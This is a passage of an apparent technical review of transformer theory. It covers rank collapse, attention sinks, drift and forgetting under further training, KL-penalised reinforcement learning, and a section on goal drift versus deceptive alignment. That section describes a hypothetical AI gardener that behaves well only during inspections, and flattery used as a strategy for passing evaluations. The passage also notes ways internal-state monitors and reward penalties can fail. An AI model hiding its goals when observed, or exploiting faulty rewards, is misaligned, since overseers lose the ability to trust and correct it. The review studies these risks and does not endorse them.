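Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that attention on its own can make tokens alike much faster than this. Their theorem covers networks without skip connections or feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each token separately. Subtract from every token the single vector that best approximates them all, and let r be the size of what is left. For one head, one layer gives

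r′ ≤ c·r³, with c = 4β/√d

where β limits the size of the layer's weights and d is the number of coordinates in a query. Over L layers this becomes

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r₀^(3^L)

With H heads per layer, c is H times as large. The convergence is doubly exponential, because the exponent 3^L itself grows exponentially.

The cube appears because attention weights depend on the tokens. As tokens become alike, so do their queries and keys. All tokens then get nearly the same weights, and therefore nearly the same average. For example, let the two tokens be the numbers a and −a, and let the score between two tokens be the product of their numbers. With a = 0.651, the first layer's weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

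| Layer | Weights in this layer | Difference left | Difference left if the weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.47 | 2.7% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5002, 0.4998 | 0.0008% | 6.4% |

The bound guarantees collapse only if c·r² starts below 1. With c = 1 and r = 2, it allows r to grow to 8, which rules out very little. But Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range. When they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens quickly became alike in both untrained and trained versions.

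Their proof applies only when every token attends to every other, but in GPT-style models a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with bounded weights, pure attention still collapses exponentially as long as information from at least one token can reach all the others, directly or over several layers. The first token meets this condition in GPT-style models. Limiting each token to its near neighbours slows the collapse but does not prevent it.

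### Skip connections and scaling

With skip connections, information can pass through a head at each layer or bypass the layer. Dong and colleagues therefore write the output as a sum over paths that pass through none, some or all of the layers. Long paths lose the differences between tokens that short paths keep. In three small tasks, paths through a single layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65, while long paths did little better than guessing.

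Their formal result on skip connections is weaker than this suggests. They prove that infinitely many choices of weights preserve the differences at any depth, but their example sets all the value weights to zero, which switches attention off. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that skip connections keep the rank from falling for generic weights, though not for all weights.

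Full rank also does not stop tokens from becoming nearly parallel. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) studied networks with random initial weights, assuming that every token attends equally to all the others and that the feed-forward layers are linear. Each attention layer then adds the same vector to every token, so the part that tokens share grows faster than their differences. With ordinary skip connections, the average correlation between tokens approaches 1 as depth goes to infinity.

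Their remedy is to multiply each layer's output by 1/√L before adding it to the input, where L is the number of layers. For 128 token vectors of equal length that start at right angles to each other, their formulas give an average correlation of 0.97 after 12 layers without this scaling and 0.012 with it. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) arrives at the same kind of scaling and finds that dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, also prevents complete collapse at initialisation.

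Noci and colleagues also explain why collapse at the start can obstruct training. If all tokens are the same, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the queries or keys doesn't affect the output, and the gradient for their parameters is zero. Under further assumptions, the gradient's squared size is proportional to (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the correlation between tokens. At ρ = 0.97 this is about a thousandth of its value at ρ = 0. Gradient descent then makes only small changes to the parameters that could make attention more selective.

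### Feed-forward layers and normalisation

A feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token, so it cannot separate identical tokens, but it can enlarge small differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues account for this by multiplying c by the maximum factor by which the layer can stretch a difference. A larger factor means that collapse could be slower, but does not prove that it will be. It also makes the model more sensitive to small disturbances in its input.

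Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard length. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role in preventing collapse, but Wu and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two tokens of two coordinates each. The first token starts at (0, 1) and the second at (−0.5, −0.866). The second token attends equally to both, which gives an average of (−0.25, 0.067). The value weights then add twice the first coordinate to the second coordinate, giving (−0.25, −0.433). This is the second token's original vector at half the length, and normalisation restores it to full length. The first token also stays unchanged, so the two remain apart at any depth. Without normalisation, the second token would shrink and the first would dominate the next average.

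With normalisation, tokens can therefore stay distinct, but only if the value weights are suitable. Wu and colleagues also prove that with orthogonal value matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, tokens still collapse exponentially under mild conditions on their starting positions. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects all tokens in the same way, so it cannot undo the averaging.

### Lost distinctions in long inputs

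Like depth, long inputs can make representations more alike, since each token makes up a smaller share of the average. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that in attention layers with random weights, a longer context alone pushes representations towards rank 1. The cause is a gap between the attention matrix's two largest eigenvalues. In the two-token example, these eigenvalues are 1 (for the average) and 0.4 (for the difference). The paper proposes removing the dominant direction from every attention matrix.

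*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a long text to a copy in which the last token is repeated. It proves that if information about position fades to zero with distance, the model's final representations of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer. A language model uses the last token's final representation to choose the next token, so at some length it can no longer respond differently to the two texts.

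Rounding makes this happen sooner. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every item in a zero followed by 100 ones, and then in a zero followed by 101 ones. The averages are 0.99010 and 0.99020. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, both round to 0.988.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model. When the input was a string of ones, the difference between the two representations came close to the limit of machine precision after about 50 digits. Varied digits delayed this, and a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart. They also gave Gemini 1.5, then a leading model, a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last element. Gemini began to answer "one" when the row was about 300 digits long. They could not inspect Gemini's representations, so the link between this error and collapse is an inference. They found that alternating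 digits made the task easier, as their theory suggests.

A related result, on over-squashing, sets an upper limit on how strongly a token can affect the final representation. The limit depends on the attention weights along all the routes from that token to the last position. With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 such routes and the last has only one. This difference fits the finding that Gemini copied the first element of a sequence more reliably than the last. But because the result only sets an upper limit, a token with many routes may still have little influence.

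### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

In trained language models, many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of the text, which is often a marker for the beginning. This token is called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are unusually small, so a head that concentrates on it outputs almost nothing. The other tokens then pass through the skip connection nearly unchanged.

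Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn sinks to avoid over-mixing, the loss of distinctions through too much averaging. The two-token example shows how this could work. Suppose a sink with a value of zero takes 80% of each token's attention, and the other 20% divides as before. With a skip connection, each layer multiplies the difference by 1.08 and the average by 1.2. The difference relative to the average is therefore multiplied by 0.9 per layer instead of 0.7, so 59% of it remains after five layers instead of 17%.

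Their experiments partly support this account. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' representations if they had removed the opening marker. Across the Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. As the theory predicts, small models they trained developed almost no sinks with a context of 128 tokens but many with longer contexts.

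They also suggest that sinks are necessary, but this is less clear. When they removed the fixed opening marker from the input of a model trained with it, the model lost its sinks and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. However, the model had never seen text without the marker, so over-mixing may not be the only reason for the rise. Another model, trained so that tokens attended only to their own document, had a loss of 2.67 with sinks in just 28% of heads, by a looser threshold. Shorter effective contexts may have reduced that model's need for sinks.

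### Residual design and orthogonality

Newer designs change what a layer adds to its input, or how the skip connection carries that input forward. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (2025) splits a layer's output into a part parallel to the token's current vector, which only rescales that vector, and an orthogonal part, which changes its direction. It proposes updating the token with the orthogonal part. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) uses the same split to measure what layers do.

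An orthogonal update adds new information to each token, but it can still make tokens more alike. For example, adding (0, 0, 1) to the tokens (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5, even though the update is orthogonal to both.

Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025), in *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, apply orthogonality to a layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output. If it is orthogonal, small changes keep their size through any number of layers, and so do gradients on the way back. One layer with this property is

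F(x) = x − 2Bᵀ·ReLU(Bx + b)

where B is an orthogonal matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. They also prove that a weaker condition can be enough, in which the Jacobian preserves lengths only within a subspace that all layers share. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they compared six combinations of layer type and initial weights at depths from 5 to 200. Only the two designed to meet one of these conditions trained reliably at every depth. Independent random orthogonal matrices in each layer were not enough.

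These networks were not transformers. The condition also preserves small differences between inputs better than large ones. For example, with a single coordinate, B = 1 and b = 0, the layer maps both 1 and −1 to −1, even though its slope has size 1 on either side of zero.

Hyper-connections replace the single stream of a skip connection with several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer. In the manifold-constrained version, the matrix has no negative entries, and each row and column adds up to 1. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains that such matrices preserve the average signal and never amplify the streams, however many of them are multiplied together. The constraint still allows differences between streams to fade. With two streams and a matrix whose rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the difference shrinks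 to 0.4 times its size at each layer. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) separates the average of the streams from their differences, and proves that the average behaves exactly like an ordinary residual network. Since the matrix mixes streams and not tokens, the constraint does not guarantee that rank collapse is prevented.

*Force without transmission* (2026) tested whether a penalty on the representations can repair a collapse that has already happened. In networks of 9 to 11 million parameters, weakening the skip connection caused the collapse. The penalty then produced a large corrective gradient, but almost none of it reached the attention weights that completed the collapse. Restoring the skip connection let the gradient through and the rank recovered, although the loss did not return to the level of a healthy network. The result covers one kind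 of collapse in small networks, but it suggests that regularisers like those in VICReg and LeJEPA depend on an architecture that can transmit their gradients.

### From the theorems to trained language models

The theorem by Dong and colleagues does not apply directly to ordinary language models, because they have skip connections and feed-forward layers. The results of Noci and colleagues include skip connections but describe random weights, so they concern whether training can get started. Training can produce weights that counteract the averaging. In the two-token example with a skip connection, if the value weights multiply the attention output by −0.5, each layer multiplies the difference between the tokens by 0.8 and their average by 0.5, so the tokens become more distinct relative to their average.

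Measurements of trained models show much less than complete collapse. Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The token representations kept full rank in every layer, with even the smallest singular value clearly above zero, but they gradually concentrated in a narrow range of directions. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports a stronger effect, which it calls partial rank collapse, in GPT-2 Medium and an image model, where many but not all tokens had a cosine similarity of 1 with each other. The two findings may differ less than they appear to, since a set of almost parallel vectors can still have full rank.

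The review *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) considers similarity between representations a problem only when the model can no longer make the distinctions it needs. The theorem on repeated tokens identifies such a case. Unlike the results on initialisation, it does not require random weights, so it can apply to a trained model if the model's positional information fades as the theorem assumes. But it concerns long, nearly identical inputs, and a model could fail on those while its representations of ordinary text remain distinct.

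## Theory: why a model drifts under further training

The results on depth and attention describe networks with fixed weights. Drift happens when the weights keep changing, for example because a developer fine-tunes a finished model. The simplest kind of drift changes the model's representations but not its behaviour.

### Movement among equally good solutions

A network with one input x, two hidden units and one output can produce the same output from different representations. Suppose the first layer has weights u = (1, 0) and the last layer has weights w = (1, 0). The representation is then (x, 0) and the output is x. Rotating both weight vectors by the same angle, to (0.6, 0.8), changes the representation to (0.6x, 0.8x), but the output is 0.36x + 0.64x, which is still x. The same holds for every other angle, so the equally good solutions form a circle.

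Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how training moves a network among such solutions. Their network has two layers of weights, U and W, and computes WUx from an input x. Replacing W by WQ and U by Q⁻¹U leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. With weight decay, the loss stays the same only if Q also preserves lengths, as a rotation does.

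The solutions with the lowest loss resemble the floor of a valley. Each training step uses a random example, whose gradient differs from the average, so the step pushes the weights in a partly random direction. If the weights move up the sides of the valley, the slope pulls them back, so they stay close to the floor. There is no slope along the floor itself, so pushes in that direction add up to a random walk and the representations gradually rotate.

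In this model the noise comes from weight decay. The network learns to reproduce its input, and without weight decay it could fit every example exactly, which would make every gradient zero. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, so each example still produces a gradient that moves the weights in a different direction. The representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly, which agrees with experiments on the part of the brain that processes smells.

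Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can speed up this movement. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) begins with a one-layer network that compresses n inputs into m outputs by keeping the m directions in which the data vary most. Once the network has learned these directions, an example changes the weights only if it has both a part along them (the relevant part) and a part outside them (the irrelevant part). An example with no irrelevant part leaves nothing to correct, and one with no relevant part produces zero output and therefore no update.

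When the relevant directions have variance 1 and the irrelevant ones a small variance v, the drift rate per update is approximately

(η³v²/8)·(m − 1)·(n − m)

where η is the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step. Doubling v makes the drift four times as fast, and halving η makes it eight times slower. With 30 outputs, going from 50 inputs to 80 raises the number of irrelevant directions from 20 to 50 and the rate by a factor of 2.5.

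A network that learns from target outputs drifts even without task-irrelevant inputs, but such inputs make it drift faster. If 10 of 100 input directions matter to the task and the other 90 have variance 0.2, Pashakhanloo's formula gives a drift 75% faster than if those 90 had zero variance. Irrelevant noise also sped up the drift in a simulated network with ReLU units.

The derivations assume linear networks, small learning rates and data from an unchanging source. They also assume that training continues after the network has reached its best performance. A deployed model with frozen weights does not drift in this way.

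### When representational drift matters

Behaviour can remain stable during representational drift because the last layer changes along with the representations. A separate decoder fitted to the earlier representations does not change with them. In the example, a decoder with the original weights (1, 0) would output 0.6x from the rotated representation, and 0 after a quarter turn. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, simulated such drift and found that a linear decoder fitted at the start quickly lost accuracy. A safety monitor that reads a model's internal state could therefore fail after further training even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

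Braun and colleagues also changed a trained digit classifier so that its representations of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the class it predicted for any training image. For two-layer linear networks, they prove that representations can still vary without affecting the outputs when the network must be robust to noisy inputs or perform well on new data. Robustness to noise in the weights does limit this variation, because it favours solutions with small representations and small output weights. In all these solutions, the similarities between representations of different inputs are the same, though the representations can still rotate. A rotation would therefore invalidate a monitor based on fixed coordinates, but not one based on these similarities.

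Movement along the valley floor can also change behaviour, because the loss is constant there only on the training data. Suppose the example network has a second input that is always zero in training, with first-layer weights (0, 1). The output weights start at (1, 0), so the network multiplies this input by 0. During training, the second input's first-layer weights get no gradient and stay fixed while the others rotate to (0.6, 0.8). The network now multiplies the second input by 0.8, although its outputs on the training data are unchanged. Weight decay would slowly shrink the unused weights and weaken this effect.

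### Forgetting and curvature

Training on a new task can make a network much worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much worse depends on which weights move as well as how far. Let θ* be the weights at a minimum of the old loss. The slope there is zero, so for a small change the old loss rises by about

½ Σ hᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

if the parameters do not interact, where hᵢ is the curvature for parameter i. Suppose one parameter has curvature 10 and another has 0.1. A step of 0.5 in the first raises the old loss by ½ · 10 · 0.25 = 1.25. The same step in the second raises it by only 0.0125.

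*Structural Origins of Catastrophic Forgetting in Self-Supervised Continual Learning* (Huang, 2026) applies this idea to a network that learns images without labels. The size of an update affects both learning and forgetting, so Huang looks for a separate effect of its direction. The thesis derives a bound on forgetting that depends on how much updates point along the old task's high-curvature directions, and reports that this quantity correlates with measured forgetting. The evidence comes from one training method.

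Elastic weight consolidation turns curvature into a safeguard. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced it as a set of springs that hold important weights near their old values. The loss for the new task becomes

new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where λ sets the strength of the springs. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives the old data. It is large if a small change in the parameter would greatly alter the model's predictions, and near a well-fitted minimum it approximates the curvature.

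The penalty can be derived from probability. Training on the old task makes some weights more plausible than others, and the resulting distribution over weights is the starting point for the new task. This distribution is too hard to compute exactly, so the method approximates it with a bell curve centred on θ*. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which is why the penalty acts like a set of springs.

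Suppose both parameters start at 0 and the new task's loss is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², which is lowest when both equal 1. With λ = 1, each parameter stops at 1/(1 + Fᵢ). The table compares this with no penalty, and with a penalty that is equally strong on both parameters and set to protect the old task just as well.

| Penalty | θ₁ (curvature 10) | θ₂ (curvature 0.1) | Rise in old loss | New loss left, from 1.00 |
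|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Springs of equal strength | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Springs weighted by F | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The weighted springs let the new task use the parameter that the old task hardly needs. *Fishers for Free* (2025) found the same advantage in practice. Weighting parameters by Fisher information worked significantly better than treating them all alike. The paper also found that an estimate from the squared gradients many optimisers already store could replace the usual calculation of Fisher information.

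Elastic weight consolidation's most doubtful assumption is that parameters act independently. Suppose two parameters each have curvature 1 and interact with strength 0.9. Moving both up by 0.5 raises the old loss by 0.475, whereas moving one up and the other down by the same amount raises it by 0.025. The method predicts an increase of 0.25 in both cases. A full table of interactions would correct this, but for a model with a billion parameters it would have 10¹⁸ entries. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes the full table as computationally impractical for large language models and approximates it one layer at a time. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes an approximation that keeps one dominant direction of interaction.

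The quadratic formula also holds only near θ*, and long fine-tuning can take a model far from it. The original derivation covers two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Huszár has questioned its use for more than two. *SLE-FNO* (2026) points out that strong penalties for moving away from θ* can also make later tasks slower or harder to learn.

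The estimate of F also depends on which old data is sampled. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A language model has far more kinds of behaviour than a ten-class classifier. If the sample contains no requests that the model should refuse, F does not measure which weights its refusals depend on, and the springs may leave those weights free to change.

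Replay avoids the approximation by mixing stored examples of the old task into the new training. Training then uses the old loss directly, including any interactions between parameters. In the table's example, the old loss is exactly quadratic, so replay with equal weight on both tasks gives the same result as the weighted springs. When the old loss is not quadratic, replay can work where the quadratic formula fails. Like the springs, it protects only what the stored examples cover. Huang adds that without labels it is hard to decide how often to sample each kind of example, and that a poor choice can lead to overfitting or underfitting. Original examples are preferable to model-generated ones, since training on models' own output risks model collapse.

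### A penalty on changed answers

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise changes in the answers rather than the weights. Let π_ref(a) be the probability that the starting model, called the reference, gives answer a to a prompt, and let r(a) be the answer's reward. Training looks for new probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a)·r(a) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the divergence turns the objective into

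−β Σ π(a) · log[ π(a) / (π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)) ]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns these products into probabilities,

π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is π = π*.

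Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the second answer's probability is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39 before rescaling, which gives 0.739/(0.9 + 0.739), or about 45%. The model still gives the first answer more often. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, and the second answer's probability rises above 99.9%. The divergence from the reference model is 0.41 nats in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

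The formula also shows that a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference, including its faults. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference. For example, if the reference cites an invented source with probability 0.3 and gives an equally convincing honest answer with probability 0.1, and both receive the same reward, the ratio remains 3 to 1 at every β.

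The penalty also does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting a faulty reward. Suppose an answer that the scoring system wrongly rewards has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and a reward of 1, while every other answer has a reward of 0. Its probability rises to about 2% at β = 0.1 and to 99.8% at β = 0.05.

These results describe the exact optimum for one prompt. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, and training usually stops before the optimum. The penalty also applies only to the training prompts, so it does not directly limit changes on other prompts. Elastic weight consolidation uses a closely related penalty. For small changes, the sum ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, again ignoring interactions between weights. It measures this divergence on the old data, whereas the usual reinforcement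 learning penalty measures it on the new task's prompts.

*RL's Razor* suggests why the second measurement may still be informative about forgetting. In one of its experiments, a network is shown a handwritten digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity. Suppose the starting model gives an image of a 4 the probabilities 0.3 for "4", 0.1 for "0" and 0.6 for odd digits. The fully correct distribution closest to the starting model keeps the two even answers in the same ratio, with 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "0", and its divergence is 0.92 nats. Fine-tuning on the label "0" every time would also give fully correct answers, but with a divergence of 2.30 nats. The formula for π* approaches the first solution as β goes to zero. In the experiment, forgetting followed the same curve against divergence under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, so how far the model moved mattered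 more than which training method was used.

*Retaining by Doing* explains the advantage of reinforcement learning differently. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the ideal distribution to the model's, which favours covering all of the ideal answers. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which favours concentrating on some of them. Reinforcement learning forgot less in the paper's experiments on language models, although concentration might be expected to cause more forgetting. In simulations with one-dimensional bell curves, supervised fine-tuning could forget less when the starting distribution had a single peak, but reinforcement learning forgot less when it had several. The explanation therefore requires language models to resemble the case with several peaks. This is plausible because they can answer most prompts in several distinct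 ways, but one-dimensional curves are far simpler than text.

### Goal drift and deceptive alignment

A change in behaviour does not reveal whether a model's goals have changed. In *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, Young (2025) tries to separate two reasons a model might not do what people want. In goal drift, the model openly pursues a goal other than the intended one, while in deceptive alignment it hides its goal when someone is watching.

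Young illustrates the difference with two AI gardeners whose owners want natural gardens of native plants. One has acquired a geometric idea of beauty, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and explains why. The other has acquired the goal of saving effort. It plants native flowers before inspections and lets grass take over afterwards.

The formal definitions of goal drift and deceptive alignment use mutual information, I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. H is the human's intended goal, A is the model's actual goal and B is its behaviour. In goal drift, I(H;A) is much smaller than the entropy of H (the total uncertainty about what the human wants), and I(A;B) is the same whether or not the model is observed. In deceptive alignment, I(A;B) is much smaller when the model is observed than when it is not.

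The first condition depends on how well one goal predicts the other, not on whether they agree. Suppose half of all owners want wild gardens and half want formal ones, and every gardener pursues the opposite of its owner's wish. H then determines A, so I(H;A) equals the entropy of H, its maximum. By the formula there is no goal drift, even though no owner gets the garden they want. If all owners want wild gardens, the entropy of H is zero and the condition cannot hold, whatever the gardeners do. A workable definition would have to compare the content of the two goals.

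Young also uses "drift" more broadly than this report uses "behavioural drift". Young's term covers any gap between the intended and actual goal, even in a model that never had the right one. Young lists as a limitation that the account does not model change over time. Another limitation is that nobody can observe the actual goal, A, directly. Experiments can measure changes in the values and goals a model expresses, but inferring its actual goal from them takes further assumptions.

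The second condition suggests a more practical test, which is to compare a model's behaviour with and without signs that it is being observed. Flattery, for example, could come from a learned goal of pleasing users or from a strategy for doing well in evaluations. Only the strategic flattery should decrease when the signs of observation are removed. The test fails if the model detects that both situations are tests.

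Young proposes an experiment in a simple grid world, where one kind of item earns a reward during evaluation and another earns a higher reward in deployment. An agent that collects whichever item earns more reward would behave differently in evaluation and deployment, as predicted. But it could do so just by following the rewards, without deceiving anyone. The pattern is therefore evidence that behaviour depends on observation, and deception is only one possible reason.

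### Reversing an adaptation

Konduru (2026) argues in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that training which changes a model's shared weights is structurally irreversible. The same weights support many behaviours, so new training mixes its effects with everything the model could already do. Without a saved copy of the original weights, a developer who wanted to undo drift would have to search for weights that restore the old behaviour, with no guarantee of finding them.

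Konduru's alternative is to freeze the original weights and train a small removable set of extra ones, often called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. To compare the two approaches, Konduru defines a recoverability factor,

1 − KL(original ‖ recovered) / KL(original ‖ adapted)

If adaptation moves a model by 2 nats and an attempted reversal leaves 0.5, the reversal has removed three quarters of the shift, so the factor is 0.75. In tests on two language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the factor was 0 for direct changes to the weights and 1 for removable adapters.

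The contrast largely follows from the set-up. Konduru allowed no saved copy of the old weights and so restored nothing, which is why the direct changes scored 0. A developer who has a copy can reload it and also score 1. The argument matters more for someone who receives only the modified model, such as a user who downloads a fine-tuned model whose original was never published.

Restoring a saved copy or removing an adapter also undoes the wanted changes along with the unwanted ones. If an adapter has taught a model medical vocabulary and a habit of agreeing with users, removing the adapter removes both. Konduru notes that reversibility does not make an adaptation safe or stop it from degrading performance. Nor does it repair faults in the original model.

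### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

A developer could try to prevent drift by making a model resist change, but the model would then also resist useful corrections. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) formalises this trade-off for agents that learn from human judgements. A fixed prohibition guarantees that the agent will never take the prohibited action, even if evidence shows that the rule was a mistake. An agent that learns can respond to such evidence, but a strong initial belief slows it down. Suppose the initial belief that people disapprove of an action counts as much as 100 observations. If people always approve, the agent needs 100 observations before its estimate reaches even odds, compared with 10 if the belief counts as 10. *Alignment by Socialization* concludes that designers should decide which choices remain open to learning, based on how harmful a violation would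 be and how confident they are in the rule.

*Selective Rigidity*, by Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu, presents an impossibility result for agents that learn during long conversations. Users may pressure such an agent to abandon its declared identity, for example by falsely claiming authority or planting false memories, but they may also offer legitimate corrections. Selective rigidity is the ability to resist the pressure while accepting the corrections. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if a gate uses only the agent's current output to decide whether to accept a change, its score for selective rigidity cannot exceed ¼ + ε, where ε is a small allowance.

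A limit of one quarter can arise in a simple case. Suppose the score is the share of pressure resisted times the share of corrections accepted, and the gate cannot distinguish pressure from corrections. If it accepts each change with probability p, the score is (1 − p)·p, which is zero when the gate accepts or rejects everything and reaches its maximum of ¼ at p = ½.

The theorem applies only to gates whose only input is the current output. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a gate needs information about how the agent has changed over time. That information is one way to avoid the limit, but other information might also work. For example, if developers signed their corrections cryptographically, a gate could recognise them without a record of earlier turns.

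Their own gate uses a model of the agent's past behaviour. On a 70-turn test with two sizes of language model, it scored 0.260, compared with 0.239 for a gate that decided at random. The 95% confidence interval, 0.212 to 0.306, includes both the random gate's score and the limit of 0.25, so the experiment does not establish that the gate exceeds the limit, or even that it does better than chance.

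## Theory: whether an unwanted sub-process could survive gradient descent

Drift changes what a model does as a whole, whereas a parasitic sub-process would be one part of a model that persists while training adjusts everything around it. Nobody has proved in general whether gradient descent allows this, and the arguments on both sides rely heavily on small examples. The earliest example comes from memory networks of the early 1980s, in which learning creates unintended stable states.

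### Spurious memories in Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network consists of units that are each in state +1 or −1. The connection between units i and j has strength Tᵢⱼ. At random moments, each unit adds up its input from the others, Σ Tᵢⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the state of unit j, and takes the sign of the sum as its new state. The network stops changing once every unit has the same sign as its input. This stable state can serve as a memory, because a network that starts from a large enough part of it fills in the rest.

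Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, store a set of patterns with the rule

Tᵢⱼ = Σ μᵢˢμⱼˢ

where s runs over the patterns and no unit connects to itself. Two units that agree in most patterns get a positive connection, and two that usually disagree get a negative one. The rule makes the patterns stable if they are few and different enough, but it also makes other states stable. This is their example with 16 units:

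| | Units 1–8 | Units 9–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | + + + + − − − − | + + − + − + − − |
| Memory 2 | + + + + − − − − | − − + − + − + + |
| Memory 3 | + + − − + + − − | + − − + + − − + |
| Spurious memory | + + + + − − − − | + − − + + − − + |

Each unit in the spurious memory has the state it has in at least two of the three stored patterns. Every stored pattern agrees with the spurious memory on 12 units and disagrees on 4, a net agreement of 8. Each pattern therefore pushes each unit with a strength of 8 towards the state that unit has in the pattern, and the missing self-connection subtracts 3 from the total. On four units, all three patterns push the same way, which gives an input of 24 − 3 = 21. On the other twelve, two patterns push towards the current state and one pushes against it, which gives 16 − 8 − 3 = 5. All these inputs support the current state, so no unit switches.

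A stored memory is more stable than this mixture. Its own pattern contributes 16, the other two patterns cancel out, and every unit gets an input of 13. Hopfield and colleagues find that such mixtures are typically less stable than stored memories. As an analogy, they imagine a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", then recalls "Walter, grey".

### Unlearning

To weaken spurious memories, Hopfield and colleagues start the network in a random state, let it settle into some stable state f, and apply the storage rule in reverse:

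ΔTᵢⱼ = −ε·μᵢᶠμⱼᶠ

where ε is small. In the 16-unit example, each unlearning step on the mixture reduces the inputs that hold it in place by 15ε, but reduces those of a stored memory by at most 7ε. With ε = 0.01, the mixture becomes unstable after 34 steps. By then the stored memories still have inputs of at least 10.6.

In practice, many random starts end in real memories, and unlearning weakens those too. The memories that attract the most starts are weakened the most, so unlearning also makes the memories more equally easy to recall. In a simulation with five memories in 32 units, the easiest memory to reach initially attracted about three times as many random starts as the hardest. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and lowered the share of starts that ended in spurious memories. Too much unlearning destroys the real memories.

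Hopfield and colleagues also tried limiting the connection strengths and adding a threshold to the units, but neither helped. They suspected that unlearning works because it uses information about which states the network reaches. Crick and Mitchison had independently proposed that dream sleep does a similar job in the brain. They hypothesised that random stimulation excites unwanted patterns of activity, which they called parasitic modes, and that a reversed form of learning then weakens them.

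A spurious memory does not meet the working definition of a parasitic sub-process. It has no connections of its own, so an investigator could not ablate it separately. The storage rule also does nothing to remove it, since the rule only adds up patterns without checking the resulting states. The example therefore shows that learning can create unwanted stable behaviour when nothing opposes it. Gradient descent opposes anything that raises the training loss, which makes it much harder for such behaviour to survive.

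### Optimisation daemons

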